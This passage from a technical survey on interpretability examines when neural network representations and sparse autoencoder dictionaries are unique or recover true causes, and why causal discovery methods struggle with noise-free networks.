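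If a representation is correct in every run, it is also consistent across runs. Suppose each of two runs lies within $\delta$ of the causes after a suitable rotation. Applying the first run's rotation and then undoing the second's brings the first run within $2\delta$ of the second. If the transformations can stretch distances, the bound is $2C\delta$, where $C$ limits the stretching.

Consistent representations can still be incorrect, because a training problem can have one stable solution that is wrong. Nelson and colleagues illustrate this with a straight line fitted to data from a curved relationship. If $y = x^2$ and $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, least squares with unlimited data always returns the line $y = x - \tfrac{1}{6}$, although the true relationship is curved. Similarly, every training run of the network that detects whether the robot stands to the left of the ball might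 learn the gap between the two objects, although the latent causes are their positions.

ICA researchers have often used the two notions interchangeably, and Nelson and colleagues offer a reason. Pierre Comon's 1994 theorem on linear ICA establishes consistency, meaning that any two ways of unmixing the same data into independent components agree up to order and scale. If the data came from a linear mixture of independent causes, one of those unmixings gives the true causes, so the method recovers them. If the data did not come from such a mixture, there may be no independent components to find.

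### The final layer

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved the consistency result on which much of this work builds. It covers the last activation before the output in models that classify or predict the next word. Call this activation $h(x)$, let $w_y$ be the output weights for label $y$, and let $A(x)$ be the term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then

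$$\log p(y \mid x) = h(x) \cdot w_y - A(x).$$

Suppose that two models assign the same probability to every label for every input. Subtracting the equation for a reference label $y_0$ removes $A(x)$, much as subtraction removed the mixing function in the proof for ICA with auxiliary variables. What remains is

$$h(x) \cdot (w_y - w_{y_0}) = h'(x) \cdot (w'_y - w'_{y_0}).$$

If the activation has $m$ coordinates, then $m$ further labels give $m$ such equations. Stack the weight differences as the rows of matrices $W$ and $W'$, so that $W h(x) = W' h'(x)$. If both matrices are invertible,

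$$h(x) = W^{-1} W' h'(x).$$

The matrix $W^{-1}W'$ is the same for every input, so a single linear map turns one model's activations into the other's. Invertibility requires that the output weights vary in all $m$ directions, which is easy to satisfy with 768 coordinates and tens of thousands of words. A stronger conclusion would require more assumptions, because doubling every activation and halving every output weight leaves the probabilities unchanged.

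This argument does not depend on the process that wrote the text, but it assumes that the models give identical probabilities. Nelson and colleagues show that training to the optimum ensures this when, for each input, exactly one set of probabilities that the model can express fits best. Real training runs only come close, which may not be enough. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) showed that two language models can make nearly the same predictions by the usual measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, and still have dissimilar final activations. They derived a different measure of closeness under which models with similar predictions also have similar final activations.

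### Earlier layers

Interpretability researchers often study layers further back, whose activations reach the output through many nonlinear steps. Nelson and colleagues' first theorem concerns these. Let $F$ be the part of the network from the chosen layer to the output, and suppose that for nearby activations $a$ and $b$

$$\frac{1}{1+L}\lVert a-b\rVert \;\le\; \lVert F(a)-F(b)\rVert \;\le\; (1+L)\lVert a-b\rVert.$$

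If $L = 0$, the rest of the network preserves distances exactly. Suppose also that every optimum computes the same outputs. Then the activations of any two runs agree up to a rigid transformation, meaning a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

$$\varepsilon = c_m \sqrt{2L + L^2}\;\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the greatest distance between two activations, and $c_m$ depends only on the number of coordinates.

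The proof maps each activation in one network to the activation in the other that gives the same output. If neither network distorts distances, this map doesn't either, and a distance-preserving map between convex regions can only be a rigid transformation. If each network distorts distances by a factor of up to $1+L$, the map distorts them by up to $(1+L)^2$, and an existing theorem on near-isometries shows that such a map stays close to a rigid one. Convexity matters because if the activations formed two separate regions, each could rotate independently without changing any local distance.

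The theorem is more useful as a qualitative guide than as a numerical guarantee. An error as large as $\Delta$ is no match at all. Nelson and colleagues give $c_3 \approx 18.8$, so in three dimensions the bound is smaller than $\Delta$ only if $L$ is below about 0.0014. The constant in their formula never decreases as coordinates are added.

The assumptions also exclude some ordinary networks. The theorem requires $F$ to be one-to-one, but the output of the squaring network in the previous section did not depend on a two-dimensional subspace of its hidden layer, so many activations gave the same output. Two copies of that network could differ arbitrarily in that subspace and still compute the same squares.

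The extension to language models also has a gap. Nelson and colleagues apply the theorem to the earlier layers by using the result of Roeder and others for the final layer. But that result fixes the final activation only up to a linear map, while the stitching argument requires identical outputs. The stitched function therefore includes the unknown linear map, which may stretch some directions more than others. Unless the output weights also preserve distances, the argument supports a match only up to a linear map, not up to a rotation.

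Nelson and colleagues concede that the distance condition is difficult to test. They cite evidence that common techniques, such as weight decay and residual connections, push networks towards it, and they ran an experiment in which they could control it. They trained pairs of autoencoders to compress handwritten digits into two numbers, using units that multiply negative inputs by a leak $\alpha$ instead of setting them to zero. With three decoder layers, the distortion factor is at most $1/\alpha^3$, so a leak of 0.5 allows a factor of up to 8 and a leak of 1 allows no distortion. As the measured distortion fell, so did the mismatch between the two compressed spaces after the best rigid transformation, even though the autoencoders did not reconstruct the digits perfectly. However, a leak of 1 makes the network linear, so the closest agreement came from the networks least like those used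 in practice.

### Choosing the same axes

A match up to a rotation leaves the individual coordinates undetermined. Nelson and colleagues' second theorem uses ICA to choose them. Whitening first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, which reduces an unknown linear map between two runs to an unknown rotation. ICA then rotates the axes until the coordinates are as far from Gaussian as possible. The whitened activations of the two runs have the same shape but different orientations, so ICA should find the same axes in both, up to order and sign.

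Nelson and colleagues prove that a small initial mismatch $\varepsilon$ grows to no more than $K\varepsilon + K'\varepsilon^2$, where $K$ and $K'$ do not depend on $\varepsilon$. They assume that ICA has a well-defined best solution, which excludes round clouds of data points, but they do not assume that the components are independent or that they caused the data.

To see how well this works, they compared four pairs of networks, each with the same kind of architecture, loss and data. One pair was two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and another was two ResNet-18 image classifiers. The other two pairs were masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden patches of images. The errors below are average distances between matched activations, divided by the greatest distance between any two activations.

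| Pair | Match order and sign only | ICA on each network | Best rigid map | Best linear map | Share of the gap that ICA closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 25% |
| Masked autoencoders, pair A | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 59% |
| Masked autoencoders, pair B | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 38% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 40% |

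The last column shows how much ICA closed the gap between only matching coordinates and applying the best rigid map. Finding that map requires comparing the two networks input by input. ICA closed more than half of the gap for one of the four pairs. For the other three, most of the rotation that should be removable under the theorem remained.

Pythia's error after linear matching is 0.131, about three times that of the masked autoencoders, even though there is no exact linear theorem for masked autoencoders. Nelson and colleagues nevertheless describe the Pythia match as excellent. The errors are divided by the greatest distance between two activations, which makes them smaller than dividing by a typical distance would. Nelson and colleagues measured Pythia and ResNet-18 at the final layer before the output, so only the masked autoencoder results are relevant to the theorem about earlier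 layers. The table also reports average errors, whereas that theorem bounds the worst case.

### When consistent axes are the causes

Nelson and colleagues' third theorem applies the stitching argument to the latent causes, with the process that generated the data in place of the second network. It assumes that the causes $z$ generate the data without noise, as $x = g(z)$, and that an autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly. It also assumes that the decoder and the mixing function $g$ both barely distort distances. The other two theorems do not need the assumption about $g$. Because the decoder and $g$ produce the same data and both nearly preserve distances, the autoencoder's activations match the causes up to a rigid transformation and a small error. If the causes are also independent and non-Gaussian, ICA recovers them up to order and sign.

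Some simple processes satisfy the premise. When a white square moves across a black background, equal small steps change the same number of pixels wherever the square is. If the square's size also varies, a step changes more pixels when the square is large. Nelson and colleagues show that the distortion factor is then the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest sizes. With a ratio of four, the factor is 2 and the error bound is more than four times as wide as the whole range of the causes, so the theorem still applies formally but guarantees nothing. If one object can hide another, as when the robot stands in front of the ball, some movements change no pixels, and no finite factor is enough.

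The experimental results were better than such bounds suggest. Nelson and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders on four sets of images with known factors, such as the position and colour of objects, and then applied ICA. The scores below measure modularity, which is how much each learned coordinate encodes only one factor, with a maximum of 1. The β-VAE is an autoencoder designed to separate factors, and QLAE is one that restricts its coordinates to discrete values.

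| Method | Shapes3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary autoencoder with ICA | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| QLAE | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

ICA produced large gains on the three computer-generated sets. On MPI3D, the only set of real photographs, the score was 0.44 with ICA (standard error 0.12) and 0.42 without it. Nelson and colleagues' claim that the approach is state of the art holds on average against the specialised methods with continuous coordinates, but in their appendix QLAE and another discrete method beat it on all four sets.

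The set-up also departed from the theorem, which assumes that the activations vary in every direction. The autoencoders had twice as many coordinates as there were factors, so the activations did not vary in some directions. The researchers used the known factors to choose each method's settings, so the scores show the best case. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) shows that several standard scores for recovery reflect it only under particular assumptions about the data and the encoder.

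A test on cell images shows that coordinates can be useful when nobody knows the causes. Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to a large masked autoencoder trained on microscope pictures, then trained classifiers to tell whether someone had disabled a gene in the cells. They tested the classifiers on plates of cells not used in training. For the gene EIF3H, the score (an area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance) was 0.682 with the raw activations, 0.724 after whitening and 0.749 after ICA. A random rotation in place of ICA gave 0.725. The classifiers split on one coordinate at a time, so this is evidence that ICA found better axes than a random rotation for separating biology from differences between plates, but not that each axis is a biological cause.

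### One network, several dictionaries

Interpretability researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder on one layer of a single network. Another question of uniqueness is then whether a second autoencoder, trained on the same activations from a different random seed, would find the same dictionary.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that autoencoders trained with different random seeds often learn different features. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder directions and the decoder directions were similar. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds.

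Part of the explanation may be that autoencoders trained from different seeds find the same subspaces but different axes within them. If two features are always active together, their activations fill a plane, and an autoencoder that allows negative coefficients can rebuild them just as sparsely from almost any other pair of directions in that plane. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2026 finding by Gerasimov and others that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and gather in subspaces that do recur from seed to seed. The ambiguity therefore looks more like the old problem of factor rotation than like noise.

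Stability between seeds would not settle which dictionary to use, because the researcher also chooses its size. Two seeds could agree perfectly at every size while the features differed from one size to the next. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries only add what smaller ones lack. They inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and found that some added information the smaller one had missed. They also trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary directions of the first, and it often split a feature into simpler ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. Small dictionaries therefore miss information, and not all features in large ones are basic units.

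Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask what it would take for the result to be unique at a given size. Let $a(h)$ be the list of feature amounts, or code, that an autoencoder assigns to an activation $h$, and let $D$ be the matrix of its directions. Their definition requires that any two runs satisfy

$$\lVert a(h) - \Pi\, a'(h)\rVert \le \varepsilon_a, \qquad \lVert D - D'\Pi^{\mathsf T}\rVert \le \varepsilon_D$$

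for some reordering $\Pi$ that may also flip signs. So both the directions and the amounts have to agree.

Two autoencoders can have the same feature directions and still represent an activation differently. Suppose both use the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, and allow two active features at a time. The activation $(2,1)$ is 2 times the first direction plus 1 times the second, and also about 2.12 times the third plus 0.71 times the fourth. The two autoencoders could therefore give it codes with no active feature in common. Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that for any autoencoder with a suitably bad dictionary, there is another that reconstructs equally well with different codes.

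Two different sparse codes can rebuild the same vector only if some combination of directions cancels, because the difference between the codes is then a non-zero code that rebuilds to zero. A classical remedy is the restricted isometry property, which requires every sparse code to have about the same length as the vector it rebuilds. Checking this for 4,096 directions with 40 active at a time would mean examining more than $10^{96}$ combinations. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that occur in the data. If this weaker condition holds, features occur in varied enough combinations, and reconstruction error is small, then two autoencoders must have nearly the same directions and codes. The remaining difference vanishes as the error goes to zero.

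They built autoencoders to meet these conditions. One change lets features take negative values, another penalises directions that nearly cancel, and a third replaces the simple encoder with one that refines its output in five steps. On synthetic activations made from 4,096 known directions, the version with all three changes was almost perfectly stable. The average cosine of the angle between matched directions was 0.999, against 0.606 for a standard autoencoder.

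On activations from Pythia-160M, the order reversed. The version whose only change was to allow negative amounts was the most stable, with a similarity of 0.873, and two runs typically shared about 31 of 40 active features. The standard autoencoder reached 0.813 and about 23 shared features. The version with all three changes reconstructed the activations best but was the least stable, at 0.797 and about 22. On activations from a vision model, the penalty without the multi-step encoder did give the most stable codes.

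Nelson and colleagues attribute the failure of the full version on real activations to the difficulty of optimising it. It may instead have failed because real activations are not sparse sums of fixed directions, as the synthetic ones were by construction. In that case, there would be no correct dictionary for a better optimiser to find. The experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

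More data also makes features more reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. For one type of autoencoder on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2.2% to 16.9% and then 28.9%. For a ReLU autoencoder, it rose from 28.4% to 47.3%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller sizes, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features have stabilized. In one weakly matched pair, the feature from the small run responded to the word "average" and nearby statistics, while its counterpart responded to mathematical formatting.

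Ghosh and colleagues did not compare the reference with a second run on 500 million activations, so these figures do not show how stable the reference itself is. Two of the three matched pairs they print have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from independent random weights. The runs may therefore have shared a starting point, which would make agreement more likely. Their theorem on when small and large runs converge doesn't help here, because it assumes that the optimal features are unique.

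Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello call this kind of uniqueness a bare minimum for interpretability because, they argue, two different mechanisms cannot both be correct. The two-bit network in the previous section is a counterexample, since two different accounts of it were both sound. Still, when dictionaries from different seeds disagree, neither can be treated as the only right one.

Researchers answer all these questions by comparing activations, causes or dictionaries with one another. They don't change an activation and rerun the later layers, so none of the answers shows that the network uses what they found. The position of the tree in the robot pictures could pass every test even if it had no effect on the output.

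| Question | What should be unique | Evidence so far | What a positive answer does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the representation consistent? | One layer's activations across training runs, up to a linear map or rotation | Theorems for final layers, and for earlier ones that barely distort distances; errors of 0.036 to 0.175 after the best linear map | That any coordinate is a cause of the data |
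| Is the representation correct? | The match between the activations and the latent causes, in every run | A theorem for noise-free mixing that barely distorts distances; large gains from ICA on three synthetic image sets, none clear on real photographs | That later layers depend on the causes |
| Is the sparse dictionary unique? | The directions and codes for one layer of one fixed network | 30% of features shared between seeds in one large dictionary; near-perfect stability on synthetic activations only | That the directions are causes of the data, or the variables that the network computes with |

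## Noise assumptions applied to a network that has no noise

Theorems about recovering latent causes apply to random processes, and many depend on where the randomness enters. In the usual structural causal model, every variable has its own exogenous noise. A trained feedforward network has no such noise, because its input and weights determine every activation. How much this matters depends on how a researcher interprets the activations.

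### Two readings of an activation

One possibility, the measurement reading, is that activations are measurements of the world. In the robot pictures, a camera turned the positions of three objects into pixels, and the network then turned the pixels into activations. On this reading, the network is the last part of the measuring instrument, the mixing function is $h_\ell \circ g$, and a theorem applied to the activations is supposed to recover $z$.

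The other possibility, the mechanism reading, is that activations are the variables of a causal model of the network itself. Arrows run from the units of one layer to the units of the next, and a theorem is supposed to recover those arrows or the hidden variables behind them.

The measurement and mechanism readings are easy to confuse. Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds one feature that is active on mentions of rain and another on mentions of umbrellas. A causal discovery algorithm, which infers a causal graph from data, draws an arrow from the first to the second. On the measurement reading, the arrow means that rain makes people carry umbrellas. On the mechanism reading, it means that changing the rain feature inside the network would change the umbrella feature. If the network detects rain and umbrellas from separate words, only the first claim is true.

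### Separate noise for every variable

Most methods for inferring causal graphs assume that each variable has at least one varying random input that no other variable receives. Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*, call this the distinct source assumption. They point out that under this assumption no variable can be a deterministic function of the others or of hidden common causes. On the mechanism reading, every unit after the input is such a function, so the assumption fails at all of them.

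On the measurement reading, the world does supply noise. Suppose that each pixel of the robot pictures has a small random error of its own. The analysis concerns units, though, and two units that read the same pixel receive the same error. Take a linear layer $h = Wx$ and let $D$ be the diagonal covariance matrix of the pixel errors. Their contribution to the activations has the covariance matrix $WDW^{\mathsf T}$, whose entry for units $i$ and $j$ is

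$$\sum_k W_{ik} W_{jk} D_{kk}.$$

This sum runs over the pixels that both units receive input from. It is zero only if they share no pixels or if the contributions happen to cancel. Camera errors that are uncorrelated across pixels therefore usually become correlated across the units of a layer.

Theorems that assume no noise carry over to activations more easily. The theorem on nonlinear ICA with an auxiliary variable allows any smooth invertible mixing function. If a layer is smooth and gives different inputs different activations, then $h_\ell \circ g$ is also smooth and invertible, and the theorem covers it. Theorems that restrict the mixing function are less robust to adding a layer. Each pixel of a picture may depend on only one object, but one layer that connects every unit to every pixel removes that sparsity. A researcher would then need an assumption about the camera and the network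 together, which is much harder to defend than one about the camera alone.

### How determinism breaks faithfulness

The most common causal discovery algorithms use conditional independences. Two variables are independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning one of them gives us no information about the other. A rule called d-separation determines which of these independences a causal graph implies. Under this rule, two variables are independent given a set of other variables if that set blocks every path between them, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. The set blocks a path if it includes a variable on the path, other than one that two arrows on the path point into. A path is also blocked if two of its arrows point into the same variable, unless the set includes that variable or something it causes. In the chain $X \to Y \to Z$, holding $Y$ fixed blocks the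 only path, so $X$ and $Z$ are independent given $Y$.

Faithfulness is the assumption that an independence in the data implies a separation in the graph. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) lists deterministic functions among the ways it can fail.

As an example of the failure, let $X$ be the roll of a die. Let $Y$ be 1 if the roll is even and 0 if it is odd, and let $Z$ be a copy of $Y$ that is wrong one time in ten. The true graph is $X \to Y \to Z$. The PC algorithm, a standard search method, starts with a line between every pair of variables. It deletes the line between two variables if it finds a set of other variables given which they are independent.

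Given $Y$, $Z$ is independent of the exact roll, so the algorithm correctly deletes the line between $X$ and $Z$. But it also tests $Y$ and $Z$ given $X$. The roll determines $Y$ (if it was 4, for example, $Y$ must be 1), so $Y$ and $Z$ are independent given $X$, and the algorithm deletes the true line between them. It ends with $Z$ not connected to any other variable, although $Z$ is 1 with probability 0.9 after an even roll and 0.1 after an odd one.

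In *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*, Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023) give this chain for any $Y = f(X)$ and conclude that the PC algorithm is not sound when variables are deterministically related. In *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2024) use the same chain to argue that determinism always violates faithfulness.

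Unlike $Z$ in the die example, which has some noise, the units in a network have none. In a chain of ten units where each is a function of the one before, holding the first fixed makes the other nine constant, and a constant is independent of everything. A search that tries holding each unit fixed in turn will therefore keep at most the link between the first two units. More generally, any two units are independent given the network's input, whether or not a weight connects them.

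The standard defence of faithfulness is that violations have probability zero if the parameters are drawn at random. Marx and colleagues cite a proof of this for acyclic systems without hidden common causes that are either linear with Gaussian noise or discrete. Their example of a violation is a contraceptive pill that raises the risk of thrombosis directly but also lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. The pill and thrombosis appear unrelated only if the two effects cancel exactly.

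That defence does not help much with networks. Their noise variances are exactly zero by design, so they are among the exceptions. Training can also produce cancellation because it helps with the task. For example, a network that has to recognise shapes in any lighting might estimate the brightness of the scene and subtract it from a unit that mixes shape with brightness. Successful training would then make the output independent of brightness even though two paths connect them.

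### D-separation

Dan Geiger (not the Geiger of causal abstraction), Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl published a corrected criterion in 1990, called D-separation with a capital D. Shachter, in *Bayes-Ball*, states it as follows. Let $K$ be the set of variables held fixed. Add to it every deterministic variable whose direct causes are all in the set, and repeat until there is nothing left to add. Call the enlarged set $F_K$. It contains everything that $K$ settles. A path is now blocked if it meets either of these conditions:

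- Some variable on the path, including either end, belongs to $F_K$ and is not a point where two arrows meet.
- Two arrows on the path meet at a variable that is not in $K$ and has no effects in $K$.

In the die example, holding $X$ fixed puts $Y$ in $F_K$. Since $Y$ is at one end of the path to $Z$, the path is blocked, and the criterion correctly implies that $Y$ and $Z$ are independent given $X$. Shachter proved that $K$ D-separates two sets of variables if and only if they are independent given $K$ in every distribution that fits the graph and its deterministic variables.

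The 2013 papers cited here date from around 1990 and were put online later. *Causal Networks* (2013) describes ID-separation, which extends d-separation by also blocking a path if the variables held fixed determine some node on it. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (2013) notes that this certifies every independence that d-separation does, and more. The most informative version for neural networks is in *A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence* (2013), which tests for D-separation by rewriting the graph. If a deterministic variable is not held fixed, the method replaces each arrow leaving it with arrows from that variable's direct causes.

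Applying this to a feedforward network with no hidden unit held fixed replaces the arrows out of the first hidden layer with arrows from the input, then does the same for the second layer, and so on. In the end every unit has arrows only from the input coordinates, so the graph doesn't show whether one hidden unit feeds another. Two hidden units are then dependent because they share input coordinates or because their input coordinates are related in the data.

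D-separation uses only the functions that the graph lists, which run from causes to effects. If a function is invertible, its output also determines its input, and this produces further independences. Suppose that $V_1$ influences both $V_3$ and $V_4$, and that $V_2$ is an exact copy of $V_1$ with no effects of its own. Then $V_2$ determines $V_1$, so $V_3$ and $V_4$ are independent given $V_2$. D-separation does not imply this independence because the graph lists only the function from $V_1$ to $V_2$. Similarly, if a layer gives each input its own activation, which is one of the assumptions behind Sutter and colleagues' result on unrestricted alignment maps, then that activation determines the input and therefore every unit in the network, including those in earlier layers.

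Some independences also depend on exact probabilities rather than on determinism as such. Shachter describes a contest in which a player wins a prize if two coins match. If both coins are fair, seeing one of them doesn't change the probability that the player wins, although that coin is a direct cause of the result. The same is true of the two-bit network from the section on computed features, which outputs "yes" if exactly one bit is 1. When the bits are fair coins, the output is independent of each bit alone. D-separation does not predict these independences, because a slight bias in the coins would remove them.

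### Four sensors and a hidden cause that is really noise

If the cause of several measurements is hidden, we can't hold it fixed, so tests of conditional independence are of little use, but covariances can still reveal it. *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studies linear models in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus a noise term. Its method uses the rank of covariance matrices (the number of linearly independent rows). If a single hidden variable accounts for all the dependence between two groups of measurements, the matrix of covariances between the groups has rank 1.

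Suppose that four sensors measure the same quantity $Z$, each with its own error:

$$X_i = Z + E_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, 4.$$

Let $Z$ and all the errors be independent with variance 1. Each sensor then has variance 2, and any two have covariance 1. Write $c_{ij}$ for the covariance of measurements $i$ and $j$. There are three ways to split four sensors into two pairs, and multiplying the covariances within the pairs gives

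$$c_{12}c_{34} = 1, \qquad c_{13}c_{24} = 1, \qquad c_{14}c_{23} = 1.$$

The products are equal, so every matrix of covariances between two pairs has determinant zero and rank 1. This correctly indicates one hidden cause.

Now let a network read the sensors. It has four units, and the first adds two of the readings:

$$h_1 = X_1 + X_2, \qquad h_2 = X_2, \qquad h_3 = X_3, \qquad h_4 = X_4.$$

The covariance of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is $c_{12}$ plus the variance of $X_2$, which makes 3. The covariance of $h_1$ with $h_3$ or $h_4$ is 2, and the remaining ones are still 1. The three products are now $3 \times 1 = 3$, $2 \times 1 = 2$ and $2 \times 1 = 2$. The covariance matrix between the pair $(h_1, h_3)$ and the pair $(h_2, h_4)$ is

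$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with determinant 1 and rank 2, so one hidden cause no longer explains the data. If $Z$ were the only link between $h_1$ and $h_2$, their covariance would be 2. A researcher who rules out arrows between units of the same layer has to conclude that $h_1$ and $h_2$ share a second hidden cause that contributes the extra 1.

The arithmetic is right, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ do share a second source of variation. That source is $E_2$, the error of the second sensor, and its variance is the extra 1. On the measurement reading, the researcher has mistaken an instrument's error for a cause, since the sensors measured only one quantity. The mechanism reading also fails, because the network receives $X_2$ as a single number and never receives $E_2$ separately from $Z$, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ share an ordinary input, which is not hidden.

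The same covariances also fit a graph in which $h_2$ is a direct cause of $h_1$, because $h_1 = h_2 + X_1$. The equation is true, but $h_2$ does not cause $h_1$ in the network. The network computes $h_1$ directly from the sensors, so setting $h_2$ to another value would leave $h_1$ unchanged.

Nonlinear units can also raise the rank without any noise. The squaring network from earlier turned one number $x$ into $\text{ReLU}(x)$, $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x-2)$. When $x$ varies evenly between 0 and 3, no weighted sum of these three activations is constant, so their covariance matrix has rank 3. Treating the model as linear would therefore suggest three sources of variation, when there is one. In wide layers, the rank can instead be lower than the number of causes. A linear layer that expands 10 inputs into 40 units has a covariance matrix of rank at most 10, however many causes lie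 behind the data.

Dong and colleagues also assume rank faithfulness, meaning that every rank constraint in the data follows from the graph. They defend this assumption with the argument about randomly drawn parameters, which again does not apply to a network with zero noise.

### Non-Gaussian independent sources

Linear ICA uses more of the distribution than covariances do, so one might hope that it would separate the real cause from the noise. Suppose that $Z$ and the four errors are all non-Gaussian. There are five sources and four units, so ordinary ICA, which needs as many measurements as sources, does not apply. Extensions called overcomplete ICA can still estimate the mixing matrix up to the order and scale of its columns. For the four units, that matrix is

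| | $Z$ | $E_1$ | $E_2$ | $E_3$ | $E_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $h_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $h_3$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $h_4$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the raw sensors, the noise is easy to tell from the cause because each error affects one sensor, while $Z$ affects all four. In the table, however, the column for $E_2$ has two entries, so $E_2$ looks like a cause that two units share. On the measurement reading, ICA finds the right sources but does not identify which are errors and which is the cause. In a layer where every unit takes input from every pixel, each pixel's error would affect every unit, and the number of units affected would no longer distinguish errors from causes.

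On the mechanism reading, the sources should be the network's inputs, which are not independent. The four sensor readings have pairwise covariance 1, neighbouring pixels in a photograph have similar brightness, and the words in a sentence depend on one another. ICA would divide $h_2$ into $Z$ and $E_2$, although the network computes only with their sum.

### Sampled inputs as the source of variation

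Activations vary because a researcher runs the network on many inputs, and ICA and sparse autoencoders rely on this variation. However, it does not satisfy the distinct source assumption, because in each run all the activations depend on the same input.

It also means that the results depend on the dataset. If someone replaces the second sensor with a perfect one, the covariance of $h_1$ and $h_2$ falls from 3 to 2, the three products all equal 2, and the second hidden cause disappears. With a worse sensor whose error has variance 4, the covariance rises to 6 and the products become 6, 2 and 2. The network's weights are the same in all three cases, so the second hidden cause is a finding about the data. A researcher wants this on the measurement reading but not on the mechanism reading.

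A better reply for large networks is that researchers record only some of the units, and the rest can act as noise. If a recorded unit sums one recorded input and a thousand unrecorded ones, the recorded input does not determine its value, so the search no longer fails as it did with the die. But the unrecorded units are functions of the same network input as the recorded ones, so their contributions are generally correlated with the recorded units. This replaces the problem of missing noise with that of hidden common causes, which many methods, including the PC algorithm, assume do not exist.

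Another option is to treat a whole group of units as a single variable. Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation*, argue that the components of a vector may have no causal meaning of their own. A climate scientist can ask whether Pacific sea temperatures influence air pressure over the Atlantic, but a single grid point of the Pacific is not a sensible causal variable. The components may also be related almost deterministically, a problem they avoid by testing each vector as a whole. In a network, this would deal with dependence among the units of a layer, but the layer as a whole would still determine the next one.

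### Methods built for deterministic relations

Some causal discovery methods allow variables without noise. The simplest approach is to skip any test that holds fixed something that determines one of the tested variables. Günther and colleagues combine datasets from different places and include a label for each dataset among the variables. The label determines every property that is constant within a dataset, such as altitude, so they do not hold it fixed when testing what altitude influences. A researcher could likewise avoid holding the network's input fixed. But every complete layer also determines all later layers, so the only remaining tests would be those that do not hold any complete layer fixed.

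Yang and colleagues replace the distinct source assumption with a weaker one for linear models. If one variable is a direct cause of another, the effect must contain at least one random source that the cause does not. Their algorithm estimates the mixing matrix by ICA or a similar method. It then lists one variable as a possible cause of another if the first variable's sources are a strict subset of the second's. They prove necessary and sufficient conditions for a unique answer and describe this as the first such result to allow both hidden common causes and deterministic relations.

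Whether the assumption holds for a network depends on the wiring. Suppose one unit adds inputs 1 and 2, another adds inputs 3 and 4, and a third adds their outputs. If the inputs are independent, the third unit has four sources and each of the others has two of those four, so the assumption holds. In a fully connected network, every unit in the first hidden layer already depends on every input. Later units have the same sources, so no unit's sources are a strict subset of another's, and the algorithm would find no possible causes for any hidden unit. Networks whose units read small patches of an image lie in between, since the patch each unit depends on grows from layer to layer until it covers the whole image.

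Li and colleagues allow nonlinear models but assume that there are no hidden common causes. They score whole graphs instead of deleting lines one at a time. The usual score contains the logarithm of the variance left over after predicting each variable from its causes. This logarithm goes to minus infinity when a variable has no noise, so they adjust the score. Their method first finds the clusters of variables with deterministic relationships, then runs a fast approximate search over all the variables, and finishes with an exact search over the clusters and their neighbours. They limit the exact search to these variables because it is feasible only for small graphs. In a network, every unit belongs to a deterministic cluster, so the exact search would have to cover the whole network.

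The method also needs the true graph to be sparser than any other graph that fits the data, except those that imply the same independences. This fails in the die example. The true graph $X \to Y \to Z$ has two arrows, and so does $Y \leftarrow X \to Z$. The second graph implies that $Y$ and $Z$ are independent given $X$, which holds because $X$ determines $Y$. Both graphs therefore fit the data, though they imply different independences. If $X$ is a network's input and $Y$ and $Z$ are units, the graphs differ in whether $Z$ reads $Y$ or computes the same thing directly from the input. This is the question of whether $Y$ is a computed feature for the part of the network that leads to $Z$, and no dataset of activations is enough to answer it.

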